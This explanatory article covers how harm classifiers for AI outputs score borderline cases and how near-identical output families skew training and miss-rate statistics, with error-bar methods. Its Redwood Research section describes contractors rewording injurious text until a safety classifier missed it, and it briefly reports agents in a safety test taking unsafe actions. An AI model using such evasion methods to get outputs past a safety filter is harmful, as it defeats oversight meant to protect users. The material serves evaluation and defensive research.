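# How classifiers of harmful AI outputs should treat near-identical borderline cases

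## What does a harm classifier decide, and what makes an output borderline?

A harm classifier, also called a guard model, estimates how likely a chatbot's or agent's written output is to break a policy, which is a written rule about harmful content. It usually reads the output together with the prompt that led to it. Companies place harm classifiers between a language model and its users, and researchers use them to measure how often a model produces output that breaks the policy.

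Most outputs are easy to classify. The difficult ones are near the line between harmful and harmless, and they often come in groups of dozens that differ by a few words and receive almost the same score. Anyone who builds or tests a classifier has to decide how to count such a group, where to draw the line when it would split the group, and what to do if the policy leaves open what counts as harm.

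### From policy to verdict

A policy has to define what it permits as well as what it forbids. *ShieldGemma* (2024), which describes Google's family of guard models of the same name, defines six harm types in a sentence or two each. The entry on sexually explicit content permits medical terms, and the entry on violence permits descriptions of extreme injuries in a historical or educational context, so topic alone does not determine whether an output violates the policy.

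People then apply the policy to examples. The ShieldGemma team used 10,500 labelled examples for training and 4,500 for testing, half of them user prompts and half model responses. Three raters judged each example, and the majority decided its label. A two-to-one vote and a unanimous vote produce the same label, so the label does not show which examples divided the raters.

A traditional classifier learns from these examples and never receives the policy. It has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples share and how they differ from the safe ones, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the policy and the text together each time and reason about how the policy applies to the text, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the model. However, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands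 of good labels can still perform better. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model got 46.3% of texts right on an internal test, which counts a text as right only if the verdicts under every supplied policy match the reference labels.

What comes out of many classifiers is a harm score, a number between 0 and 1 where higher means more likely harmful. ShieldGemma produces it by putting a question to a language model (does this response violate the principle below?) and comparing the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. In the simplest setting,

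harm score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. The full formula has two adjustable constants. One stretches or flattens the difference between the two answers, and the other pulls every score towards 0.5. A score of 0.3 therefore means a 30% chance of harm only if the classifier is well calibrated, so that about 30% of the outputs with that score are harmful. Checking this requires labelled outputs.

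A score becomes a decision only once somebody chooses a threshold. The classifier then gives its verdict, flagging outputs that score at or above the threshold and passing the rest. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard that scores a response token by token (a token is a word or part of one) while the user is receiving it. The guard stops the response if a single token reaches 0.975 or if two tokens in a row reach 0.70. The higher threshold catches very short harmful answers, and the lower one catches a gradual drift into harm. Other developers choose quite different thresholds. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "mild" filter that replaces outputs scoring 0.5 or higher and a "strict" one that replaces those scoring 0.8 or higher, so the "strict" filter intervenes less often.

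### Filtering and grading

In deployment, a harm classifier works as a filter. When it flags a response, the application may stop the response, replace it with a refusal or send it to a human reviewer. Filters have to be fast, so OpenAI first runs small classifiers to pick out content in sensitive domains such as biology, and passes only that content to a slower reasoning model.

The same kind of model also grades outputs in evaluations. Researchers collect outputs from the system under test, the grader checks each one, and the system's safety score is the share without a violation. For example, OpenAI reports that its open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.692 on a difficult set of requests for non-violent illicit help. Because no user is waiting, a grader can be larger and slower than a live filter. The ShieldGemma paper also suggests using larger models for grading and smaller ones for filtering.

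Two error rates describe a classifier in either role. The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that it passes:

miss rate = harmful outputs passed / all harmful outputs.

The false-flag rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags:

false-flag rate = harmless outputs flagged / all harmless outputs.

Suppose a set holds 20 harmful and 180 harmless outputs, and a classifier flags 15 of the harmful ones and 18 of the harmless ones. Its miss rate is 5/20, or 25%, and its false-flag rate is 18/180, or 10%. More than half of the 33 flagged outputs are still harmless, because the set holds nine times as many harmless outputs as harmful ones. Raising the threshold never adds flags, so the false-flag rate can't rise and the miss rate can't fall. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a guard with an adjustable threshold and presents the setting as a trade-off between these two error rates.

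These errors have different effects in the two roles. In a filter, each miss shows someone harmful text and each false flag withholds a legitimate answer, and neither makes up for the other. In a grader, they can cancel out, because five misses and five false flags leave the reported total correct even though ten verdicts are wrong. They do not cancel in the set of 200 above, where the grader reports 16.5% harmful outputs and the true rate is 10%.

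Estimating a miss rate or a false-flag rate takes examples known to be harmful or harmless. The share of live traffic that a guard blocks is therefore neither rate, as *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out. The auto-tuning experiment has a related problem because it uses the same classifier to filter outputs and to compute the safety results. A harmful output that scores low enough passes the filter and is then counted as safe.

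### Four reasons why an output is borderline

An output is borderline if it lies close to the line between harmful and harmless. Classifiers usually give such outputs a score near 0.5. A score in that range can have at least four causes, which call for different remedies.

A classifier can give an uncertain score to a clear case. "Two of her ribs gave way under the horse" clearly describes an injury, but a classifier trained on few similar sentences may score it at 0.5. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, show that trouble with clear cases is common among graders. They had language models judge records of AI agents' actions against a safety policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. They counted a record as ambiguous if its human labels differed between a strict and a lenient standard. For four small models, between 18% and 43% of all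 changed verdicts were indefensible, because they followed meaning-preserving rewordings and concerned unambiguous records. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, changed its verdicts no more often after such rewordings than when the researchers reran the same prompt, but 31% of its changes were still indefensible in this sense.

More training data or a better model can remove this first sort of uncertainty, but the data must be relevant to the uncertain case. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all the training examples come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while the example to predict lies in another region and depends on a hidden fact. Even unlimited further examples from the first region provide no information about that fact, whereas a single example from the second region reveals it. Similarly, ten thousand more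 fight scenes may do little to improve a classifier that misjudges riding accidents.

In HaloGuard 2.0's first training set, nearly 98% of the harmful responses were harmful from the first token, and the guard learned to judge the prompt and largely ignore the answer. Given pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Lenin and colleagues then trained it on 106,043 further responses built around its mistakes and averaged the new model with the old one. They report that this removed 38% of the false flags on six English test sets.

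Other outputs are borderline because the text has two readings. "She shot him in the garden just before sunset" may involve a gun or a camera. A better model will detect both readings, but training on more labelled sentences won't make this one unambiguous. If the two readings are equally likely given everything the classifier receives, even a perfect classifier would score it 0.5. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, makes the general point that more examples of the same kind do not reduce uncertainty caused by overlap between the classes, but measuring something additional about each example may.

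The additional information needed is often context, and an output can be borderline because that context is missing. Whether "By evening his left hand looked just like his right" describes an injury depends on what an earlier sentence said had happened to the right hand. The simplest remedy is to give the classifier the prompt. Lenin and colleagues use the opening "Sure, here is the recipe" to show why their guard reads the prompt as well as the response. When the prompt is not enough, someone has to gather more evidence. *Judgment Sieve* (2023), a study of group decisions, proposes that moderators identify the cases that lack context and send investigators to collect evidence on them. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test set for moderating images with text, records how the right outcome changes once the missing context is supplied. Some context cannot be recovered. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke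 and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million entries in the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed one case in seven, often because nobody could tell the user's intention from the text.

The last cause is vagueness in the policy. The sentence "The strap left a red mark on her wrist, and a minute later it was gone" has one meaning and omits no relevant fact, yet it is hard to say whether it describes an injury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases. Better means of inquiry could settle a relative case. For example, a boy may look borderline obese until somebody weighs and measures him. No inquiry could settle an absolute case, because the question itself is incomplete, as with how many grains make a heap. The broken ribs are borderline only relative to a weak classifier. The red mark may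 well be an absolute borderline case, and then neither more data nor a better model can provide an answer for the classifier to learn. Philosophers disagree about whether vague words have hidden sharp boundaries, but on any of their theories, a developer who needs a verdict has to write a more exact policy or leave the case unresolved.

Some policies are unclear because they omit a case, not because they are vague in this sense. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) give the example of a ban on "offensive language" that does not mention quoting such language to teach about it. One added sentence would fix that. They also warn that such fixes often involve a choice between values, so apparently loose drafting may hide a real disagreement about what is harmful.

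An output can be borderline for more than one of these reasons, and its score does not show which ones apply. Disagreement among labellers is a better but imperfect clue. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) separates disagreement that shrinks when labellers get more context, expertise or time from disagreement that does not, but says that telling the two apart in practice is not straightforward.

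### The door example

An invented example illustrates these difficulties. The policy again forbids describing an injury, and labellers have marked 100 of the 1,100 outputs they reviewed as harmful.

| Outputs | Number | Label | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated descriptions of clear injuries | 40 | harmful | above 0.9 |
| Rewordings of "The door closed on his fingers" | 60 | harmful | 0.46 to 0.54 |
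| Unrelated harmless outputs that score near the middle | 50 | harmless | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| Other unrelated harmless outputs | 950 | harmless | below 0.2 |

The 60 rewordings form a family, meaning a group of near-identical outputs, which includes "The door shut on his fingers" and "The closing door caught his fingers". The 50 harmless outputs in the same score band have nothing in common with the family or one another except their scores.

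Any of the four causes could explain why the family scores as it does. Perhaps a door closing on fingers is plainly an injury, but the classifier was trained on too few examples involving doors. Perhaps the wording is ambiguous, because "closed on" can mean a slam or a gentle touch. The surrounding story might have settled the matter if the classifier had received it. Or the door pinched the fingers and the pain lasted only a moment, and the policy does not clearly cover pinches.

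The family makes up more than half of the outputs the labellers called harmful, so the miss rate depends heavily on whether it counts as 60 cases or one. The threshold is also hard to set, because any value between 0.46 and 0.54 may separate sentences that mean the same thing, and a value low enough to catch the whole family also catches the 50 harmless outputs. The labellers may also have been wrong, or at least too definite, in choosing "harmful", since the sentence contains no mention of anyone being hurt.

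## Why do near-identical borderline outputs accumulate?

Families such as the 60 door sentences can be a by-product of how people collect examples. In an unusually well-documented project in 2021 and 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research paid people to find a classifier's mistakes, and most of what they found was borderline.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood wanted to know whether it could make a language model avoid one kind of failure almost perfectly. It chose physical injury in fan fiction as a stand-in for a catastrophe. A generator read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a harm classifier judged whether the new sentence introduced an injury. If it did, the system discarded the sentence and drew another. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a small classifier with 304 million parameters, trained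 on 166,210 labelled continuations.

The policy was more exact than most. A sentence counted as injurious if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury already mentioned was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to begin by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted too. The label for "The door closed on his fingers" would depend on whether the door left a bruise. Labellers could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and the team treated "Unsure" as injurious in training because it wanted a cautious classifier.

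Fan fiction soon produced cases that the rule did not clearly cover. Damage to robots and skeletons did not count as injury, so labellers had to ask about vampires, which are undead but quite human, and about the Terminator, who is a cyborg. In one large group of stories, the fighters seem mindless at first but later turn out to have minds, so whether a labeller counts their wounds as injuries depends on how much of the story the labeller knows.

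Implied injuries caused a different problem. In one story, a narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, and the text continues, "It had the effect that you'd expect." An early classifier did not flag this. Redwood considered it a real failure because the generator's next sentences suggested that it had "understood" that somebody was hurt. In another story, priests turn deadly spells on a character called Fil, and the text continues, "A few did. And they were successful." The team thought this probably meant harm to Fil, but they did not count the miss as a failure because the generator continued the story as if nothing bad had happened.

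Redwood made this exemption because it cared most about future AI systems that do harm knowingly, and an injury that the generator had not understood looked more like an accident. The team admitted that it had no exact test for understanding. It could not say how many of the generator's continuations would have to mention the injury to show that the generator had understood it. The exemption does not appear in the published evaluation, where Ziegler and colleagues count it as a failure whenever the classifier passes an injurious sentence.

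The filter was reliable mainly because its threshold was very low. The threshold was between 0.0017 and 0.0021 across four versions of the classifier, so a harm score of about 0.2% was enough to reject a sentence. The false-flag rate was about 25%, which would be intolerable in many products, but it mattered little here because the generator could write another sentence. Raters preferred filtered continuations to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would have meant no loss of quality.

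Injurious continuations fell from about 2.4% to an estimated 0.003%. That estimate is based on two missed sentences among 2,447 injurious ones, and its 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.007%. It also comes from the first version of the classifier, before Redwood began adversarial training, the part of the project it cared about most. In adversarial training, people search for a classifier's mistakes and the developers add them to the training data. After three rounds, the classifier still missed two sentences out of 2,447, but contractors needed 26 minutes to find a new mistake instead of 13.

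Redwood first announced these results optimistically. It later admitted, in a notice added to the announcement, that the tone had been too positive, and in a follow-up it expressed regret for giving a misleading impression of how much it had achieved.

### How the search for mistakes ended at the borderline

The contractors could see the harm score change as they wrote. Their job was to lower it while keeping the text injurious, and for the training data they could submit an example once the score was below 0.05. The on-screen instructions asked for text that was still clearly a "Yes", but only the score gave them immediate feedback.

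A writer can lower a classifier's score for a sentence about a broken arm in two ways. One is to find wording that confuses the classifier but no human reader. The other is to make the injury less certain, for example by hinting at it or moving it into the past. The second is probably easier, because a classifier should give a lower score to text that contains less evidence of an injury. Each small edit of this kind also moves the example closer to the line between harmful and harmless.

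Ziegler and colleagues reproduce one attack edit by edit. In the first version, the narrator expects to search through more than a hundred bodies in a building, and the classifier gave it a harm score of 0.67. Twenty-three minutes into the attack, the narrator was instead ready to go tearing around "like a hundred mummified rotting bodies" in a maze, and the score was 0.002. A reader of this later version can't be sure whether the story contains any bodies or only a comparison with them.

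The labels show the same drift on a larger scale. Pairs of labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary test examples and 10.2% of adversarial ones. A misunderstanding with a supplier had also removed the "Unsure" option from the test set, so labellers with doubts had to choose, and they labelled many borderline examples "Yes".

One researcher also rated ten adversarial examples for each version of the classifier, scoring how severe and explicit the injury was from 1 to 10 without knowing which version each example had fooled. The average fell from 6.0 for the first version to 4.6 for the last, though the samples are tiny and the confidence intervals overlap. Ziegler and colleagues took the decline as a sign of greater robustness, since it suggests that clear injuries had become harder to get past the classifier. But a colleague who used the same software as the contractors, with different ideas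 about what to try, needed only about an hour to find a sentence that got through, beginning "His heart exploded, and he died instantly". At least part of the decline must therefore reflect how the contractors searched.

The contractors also relied on a handful of similar strategies and almost certainly left others untried, Ziegler told the podcast host Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. Redwood updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with its final method, so a trick that worked once kept working. The team later thought it should have collected many small batches and retrained after each one. The classifier might then have quickly learned to resist each tactic, and the contractors would have had to find new ones.

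After publication, Redwood found that the classifier had learned little from its roughly 6,000 adversarial examples. With the threshold at 0.5, it would have passed more than 99% of the held-out rewrites, although people had labelled 79% of the rewrites in the training set as injurious. Redwood attributed this to the model being too small to learn much from so few examples.

The classifier did better at the real threshold of about 0.002, and its final version caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions. Redwood suspected that this improvement was partly illusory, because the contractors' heavily edited sentences had a recognisable style. The classifier may have learned to give that style higher scores without getting better at detecting injuries. With such a low threshold, slightly higher scores for oddly written text would be enough to produce the improvement.

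Egregious failures remained. A team member spent about 40 minutes writing another passage with a sudden and explicit death, and the classifier gave it a harm score of 0.001. A reader then tried the passage on GPT-3, a far larger language model, which identified the injury when asked to go through the text step by step. So this mistake probably came from the classifier's small size. But Redwood had built the example to fool the classifier, so a search aimed at GPT-3 might still have found mistakes.

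### Labelling near the threshold

Redwood's contractors wrote their examples on purpose, but a developer who only picks existing outputs for labelling can end up with a similar collection. Labels cost money, and most outputs are so obviously harmless that labelling them adds no information.

In 2021, Redwood advised labelling sentences that score just past the threshold for acceptance. Its example was a filter that accepts only sentences with at least a 99% chance of being safe, which corresponds to a harm score of 0.01 or less. Misses are harmful sentences that the filter accepts, so labelling rejected sentences can't find any. Labelling accepted sentences that are 99.1% likely to be safe finds misses nine times as often as labelling those that are 99.9% likely to be safe, because their chance of being harmful is 0.9% rather than 0.1%.

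The factor of nine holds only if the classifier is calibrated, and Redwood described its own at the time as extremely uncalibrated. The general advice still holds as long as outputs with higher harm scores are harmful more often. Some readers objected that the classifier would learn more from labels on outputs scored at 50%, and the disagreement was partly about what such a score means.

Redwood added a caveat, which it called a "no free lunch" theorem, that a method for finding a classifier's mistakes is also a method for avoiding them. For example, if a developer finds mistakes by looking for outputs that a second model classifies as dangerous and the first classifies as safe, the developer could use the second model in the filter itself and remove those mistakes without any new labels. The search can still be worthwhile in practice, because running two models on every output takes a lot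 of compute, and using the second model once, to find training examples for the first, may take less.

Labelling near the threshold picks up whole families of near-identical outputs because they usually receive near-identical scores. In the door example with the threshold at 0.55, if the developer sends every output scoring between 0.46 and 0.54 to the labellers, the family makes up 60 of the 110 outputs in this band (55%), compared with 60 of all 1,100 outputs (5.5%). More than half of the labelling budget then goes on nearly the same question.

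A good classifier catches the obvious harmful outputs, so the ones it misses are also more likely to be borderline than harmful outputs in general. On ordinary stories, Redwood's four versions missed only four different sentences in total. The researchers considered one of these clearly injurious, because it mentioned a character who had died. The others were open to another reading or only hinted at a death. A developer who collects real misses will therefore tend to collect doubtful cases, even if nobody is trying to fool the classifier.

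### Templates, paraphrases and repeated sampling

Much of the training data for guard models is synthetic, and language models tend to repeat patterns when they generate thousands of examples. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which presents a guard model for Southeast Asian languages, cites earlier work that found many near-duplicates in synthetic safety datasets. Safe examples were often questions and harmful ones were often commands, so a classifier could learn to flag commands.

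The SEA-Guard team dealt with this by training a simple classifier that looks at which words a text contains and ignores their order. The team removed every example whose label this classifier could predict with confidence, reasoning that such examples taught little beyond a superficial cue. That cut the data from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language.

This procedure removes examples with predictable labels, which are not quite the same as near-copies. It would probably delete much of the door family, because all 60 sentences are labelled "harmful" and words such as "door" and "fingers" would predict that label. If the labellers had marked 30 sentences harmful and 30 harmless, those words would no longer predict the label and the whole family might remain. This kind of cleaning is therefore most likely to keep the borderline families that people find hardest to label.

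Test sets have the same problem. *Intent Laundering* (2026) measured how similar the entries in safety datasets are, on a scale where 1 means identical. In AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, more than 45% of the entries were near-identical to another entry at a cut-off of 0.95. At the looser cut-off of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These entries are requests rather than outputs, but a model that receives the same request in ten wordings is likely to give ten similar answers.

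Developers sometimes create near-copies deliberately. Ziegler told Filan that Redwood did so because people can check whether a text contains an injury much faster than they can write one that does. The team had GPT-3 paraphrase the contractors' handwritten examples, changing names and details but keeping the key events, until the classifier had passed five to ten paraphrases of each. This produced another 12,514 training examples from the original 1,492.

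The new examples were less useful than one would expect from their number. Labellers found an injury in only 21% of the paraphrases, compared with 46% of the handwritten examples. The selection rule may explain part of the gap, because it kept paraphrases that got past the classifier whether the injury was well hidden or had been lost in the rewriting. Paraphrasing is still common in research on guard models. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), for example, uses sets of 15 to 18 paraphrases of a single response.

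Repeated sampling can produce near-identical outputs without any paraphrasing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so developers often draw many outputs from one prompt to see what it might write. Ziegler and colleagues generated 100 alternative continuations for each harmless test example to estimate how often their filter would fail. All 100 continue the same three sentences, and the generator's biases make them even more alike. Redwood had accidentally trained its generator mostly on stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider, so when a character in a prompt asked the narrator's name, the answer was "Alex" about 70% of the time. Sampling a borderline prompt this way can yield dozens of borderline outputs that differ by a few words.

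Families also spread when one dataset borrows from another. *ExpGuard* (2026), which describes a guard for specialised fields, compared the prompts in its new dataset with those in three older ones. The overlap was 5.1% and 5.7% with two of them, but 18.6% with BeaverTails, because BeaverTails and the new dataset both take prompts from the same earlier collection. A developer who combines these two datasets for variety gets some of the same material twice.

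*StepGuard* (2026) found few close matches when it compared the task instructions in its test set with those in its training data. At least 99.7% of the test examples had a similarity below 0.90 to every training example. The guard's results are therefore very unlikely to come from having seen the test instructions before. The test set could still contain large families of near-identical examples, though, since 60 door sentences could all be unlike the training data and still be almost identical to one another.

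### What near-copies do in training

During training, each example pushes the classifier's settings in the direction that would improve the classifier's score on that example. This push is called a gradient. If two examples have the same label and produce the same gradient, adding the second has the same effect as counting the first twice. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as language models become more capable, they increasingly treat texts with the same meaning but different wording as duplicates in this sense. The finding is about language model training in general, but if it also applies to harm classifiers, a stronger classifier will learn even less from the 59 additional door sentences than a weak one, which may at least learn that "shut" and "closed" mean the same thing.

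A simple calculation shows how a family can outweigh a serious mistake. With the usual training objective, a harmful example with harm score *s* contributes a loss of −log *s*, and it pushes the classifier's raw score (the number that the classifier converts into a harm score) upwards with a strength of

push = 1 − s.

A door sentence with a score of 0.5 has a push of 0.5. An egregious example that the classifier has badly misjudged, with a score of 0.001, has a push of 0.999, about twice as much. But the 60 door sentences together have a push of 30. Even after the classifier has learned to give them all 0.9, their combined push is 6, about six times that of the egregious example. The comparison is rough because the two pushes affect different parts of the model and don't necessarily conflict.

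That extra weight is harmless if the label is right and such sentences are common in use. If the label is doubtful, one questionable decision counts 60 times. The extra weight can also lead the classifier to flag harmless sentences just because they mention doors and fingers.

The usual objective is also poorly suited to a filter with a very low threshold. Ziegler and colleagues point out that it rewards raising a harmful example's score from 0.5 to 1 as much as raising it from 0.01 to 0.02, since both double the score. With a threshold of 0.02, only the second change affects whether the filter catches the example. The team tried several objectives designed to fix this, but the resulting classifiers behaved much like the original.

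They also tried including the adversarial examples three to five times as often, which seemed to have almost no effect. They did not measure the results of either experiment rigorously, but the second suggests that extra copies neither ruin a classifier of this kind nor make up for a shortage of different examples. Paraphrases seem somewhat more useful than exact copies. Contractors took longer to fool the version trained with paraphrases than the previous version, though the attacks they used were related to those in its training data.

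Redwood concluded that it should have trained on the worst failures. It proposed paying contractors for the most egregious examples they could find instead of the lowest-scoring ones. The team called this informed speculation and moved on to simpler tasks without testing it. The idea is still plausible. A sentence in which a man's heart explodes clearly describes an injury, so if the classifier misses it, the miss reveals a gap that thousands of borderline examples had not closed.

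Ziegler also blamed the broad definition of injury. He told Filan that counting ambiguous cases as injuries had made sense for training but had filled the evaluation with borderline examples. He would have preferred a broad definition for training, so that the classifier learned to reject doubtful sentences as a safety margin, and a narrow one for evaluation that counted only clear injuries as failures.

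## Should each near-identical output count as a separate case?

The answer depends on what the developer wants to estimate. In the door example with the threshold at 0.55, the classifier catches the 40 clear injuries and misses all 60 door sentences. These verdicts give three very different miss rates, depending on how the door sentences are counted.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Miss rate | What it measures |
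|---|---|---|---|
| By output | 60 of 100 harmful outputs | 60% | performance on this list |
| By family | 1 of 41 families | 2.4% | distinct weaknesses |
| By traffic | the family's share of harmful traffic | 0.5% | harm reaching users |

### What each count measures

Counting by output gives all 100 harmful outputs equal weight. This is useful for comparing two classifiers on the same list or checking whether retraining has fixed the errors on the door sentences. But the resulting miss rate is a poor guide to anything beyond the list, because it depends on how many rewordings somebody happened to collect. The same classifier would have a miss rate of 13% with six door sentences instead of 60, and 94% with 600.

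Counting by family treats the 60 door sentences as one case and the 40 unrelated descriptions as 40 cases, so collecting more door sentences doesn't change the count. This suits a developer who wants to know how many separate problems need fixing, since a few well-chosen training examples might fix the whole family. But it gives a phrase that appears once a year the same weight as one that appears every minute.

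Counting by traffic weights each family by how often it occurs in use. The 0.5% in the table assumes that door sentences make up 0.5% of harmful traffic and that the classifier catches all the rest. Only this count estimates how much of the harmful text reaches users. It is the hardest to obtain, because somebody has to label a representative sample of live traffic. It can also go out of date, because users who learn that door sentences get past the filter may ask for more of them.

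A stricter version of the family count treats a family as missed if the classifier misses any member. At a threshold of 0.55 this changes nothing, because the classifier misses every door sentence. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and half of the door sentences score below it. The miss rate by output is then 30%. If each family counts as the average of its members' verdicts, the door family is half a miss and the rate is 1.2%. Under the stricter rule, the door family is still a full miss and the rate stays at 2.4%.

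The worst-case rule makes sense for a filter whose users can keep rephrasing until something gets through. But larger families fail more often simply because they give the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If each rewording independently had a 2% chance of getting past, 18% of families with ten members would fail, compared with 70% of families with 60. Two worst-case rates are therefore comparable only if the developer tested the same number of rewordings per family.

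The choice of rule also determines how much a doubtful label matters. If the labellers later decide that a door closing on someone's fingers is not an injury, only the 40 clear injuries remain in the harmful group, and the classifier catches all of them. The miss rate by output falls from 60% to 0, although the classifier's verdicts have not changed, because one labelling decision was counted 60 times. The miss rate by family falls only from 2.4% to 0. A developer can check for this problem by reversing the label of each large family in turn and recalculating the miss rate.

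Counting each family of near-identical outputs as one case lowers the count of missed harmful outputs but not the count of false alarms, because the 50 harmless outputs in the same score band are unrelated and remain 50 cases under either rule. This difference affects where the threshold should go.

### How much information a near-copy adds

Near-copies also make a result less certain than the number of verdicts suggests. Sixty verdicts on unrelated sentences provide much more information about a classifier than 60 verdicts on near-copies of one sentence about a door. Treating related measurements as independent is an old mistake in statistics. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) note in *GYROval*, a test of cultural values in language models, that Hurlbert called one form of it "sacrificial pseudoreplication".

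A short derivation shows how large the effect is. Suppose a test has *n* outputs in families of *m*. Each output scores 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and these scores have variance σ². If the outputs were independent, the variance of the measured error rate would be σ²/*n*. In families, each output also has *m* − 1 relatives, and its covariance with each of them is ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between two members' errors. Adding these covariances gives

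variance of the error rate = (1/*n*²) × [*n*σ² + *n*(*m* − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Survey statisticians call the last factor the design effect. Dividing the number of outputs by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent outputs that would carry as much information:

effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

If a test set has 1,000 outputs in 100 families of ten, and the correlation between errors within a family (ρ) is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 1,000 outputs then give about as much information as 182 independent ones. If the classifier gets 5% of them wrong, the usual 95% interval for its true error rate is 3.6% to 6.4%, but the corrected interval is 1.8% to 8.2%. Another classifier with an error rate of 7% would look clearly worse by the narrower interval but not by the wider one.

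With an overall error rate of 5%, a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 means that if the classifier gets one member of a family wrong, it has about a 53% chance of getting any other member wrong too. The 1,000 outputs would all count as separate cases if ρ were 0, because errors within a family would then be unrelated, but they would be worth exactly 100 cases, one per family, if ρ were 1.

Making families larger soon stops helping. Doubling them to 20 members each doubles the labelling cost but raises the effective sample size only from 182 to 190. At any family size, the effective sample size can't exceed the number of families divided by ρ, which is 200 here. Doubling the number of families instead, with 10 members in each, raises it to 364.

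Measured values of ρ vary widely. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured about 0.74 for variants of the same school mathematics problem, but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository. A harm classifier's errors on rewordings of one sentence are probably closer to the mathematics case, since a repository contains many different tasks, but a developer would have to measure this.

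The correction can also undermine claims that a model is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 independent prompts without a failure. AdvBench has 520 requests, but if they came in families of three with ρ = 0.5, they would be worth roughly 260 independent ones, and a clean result would no longer meet that standard.

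When families differ in size, the largest can dominate the results. If members of the same family always receive the same verdict, the effective sample size is the square of the number of outputs divided by the sum of the squared family sizes. For the 100 harmful outputs in the door example, that is 100² / (60² + 40), or about 2.7. The by-output miss rate of 60% describes the list exactly, but it estimates the rate for harmful outputs in general less precisely than three independent observations would.

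### Error bars when there are few families

Clustered standard errors handle families of different sizes without requiring a separate estimate of ρ. A standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if the developer repeated the test with a new sample, and a 95% interval usually extends about two standard errors on either side of the result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered version whenever the questions in a test come in related groups. It adds a term for every pair of relatives:

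clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/*n*²) × sum of (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*),

where *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the scores of two members of the same family, *s̄* is the average score on the whole test, and the sum includes each pair in both orders. If relatives tend to be wrong together and right together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If their errors are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains.

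Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions carried about as much information as 700 independent ones. On a third test, RACE-H, it was only 10% larger. A developer can't tell from the number of questions alone how large the increase will be.

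The formula fails in the door example. The ordinary standard error of the 60% miss rate is 4.9 percentage points, which gives an interval from 50% to 70%. The clustered standard error is 24 points, which gives an interval from 12% to 108%, even though a miss rate can't exceed 100%. The formula relies on the differences between families averaging out, and they can't when one family supplies most of the outputs.

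Didenko and colleagues give about 50 groups as the conventional minimum for clustered standard errors. With fewer, the confidence intervals tend to be too narrow. The door example has 41 families, which is close to the minimum but gives little assurance that the intervals are wide enough, because one family holds 60 outputs and the other 40 hold one each.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several methods on simulated data with known answers. The usual intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT). In tests of between three and 100 questions, ordinary and clustered intervals both contained the true value less often than they should have. A Bayesian model did much better. It assumes that each group of questions has its own success rate, which varies around an unknown overall rate by an unknown amount. The comparison somewhat favours this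 model because the simulated data matched its assumptions. On data that did not match them, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the usual ones.

Bowyer and colleagues also point out that when a test finds no errors, the usual confidence interval shrinks to zero width, as if the result were certain. This affects the 0.5% figure in the door example, which assumes that the classifier catches all harmful traffic apart from door sentences. The only evidence for this assumption is that the classifier caught all 40 clear injuries in the test. Even if those 40 were a random sample of the remaining harmful traffic, the result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7% on that traffic. The miss rate by traffic could therefore be nearly 8%.

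Another common method, the cluster bootstrap, imitates repeating the test. A program draws whole families at random from the existing data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, has 1,249 cases derived from 152 recorded agent runs. It resampled complete runs 10,000 times for each model. All 20 models still took unsafe actions more often when no safe option was available, and none of the intervals for the difference included zero.

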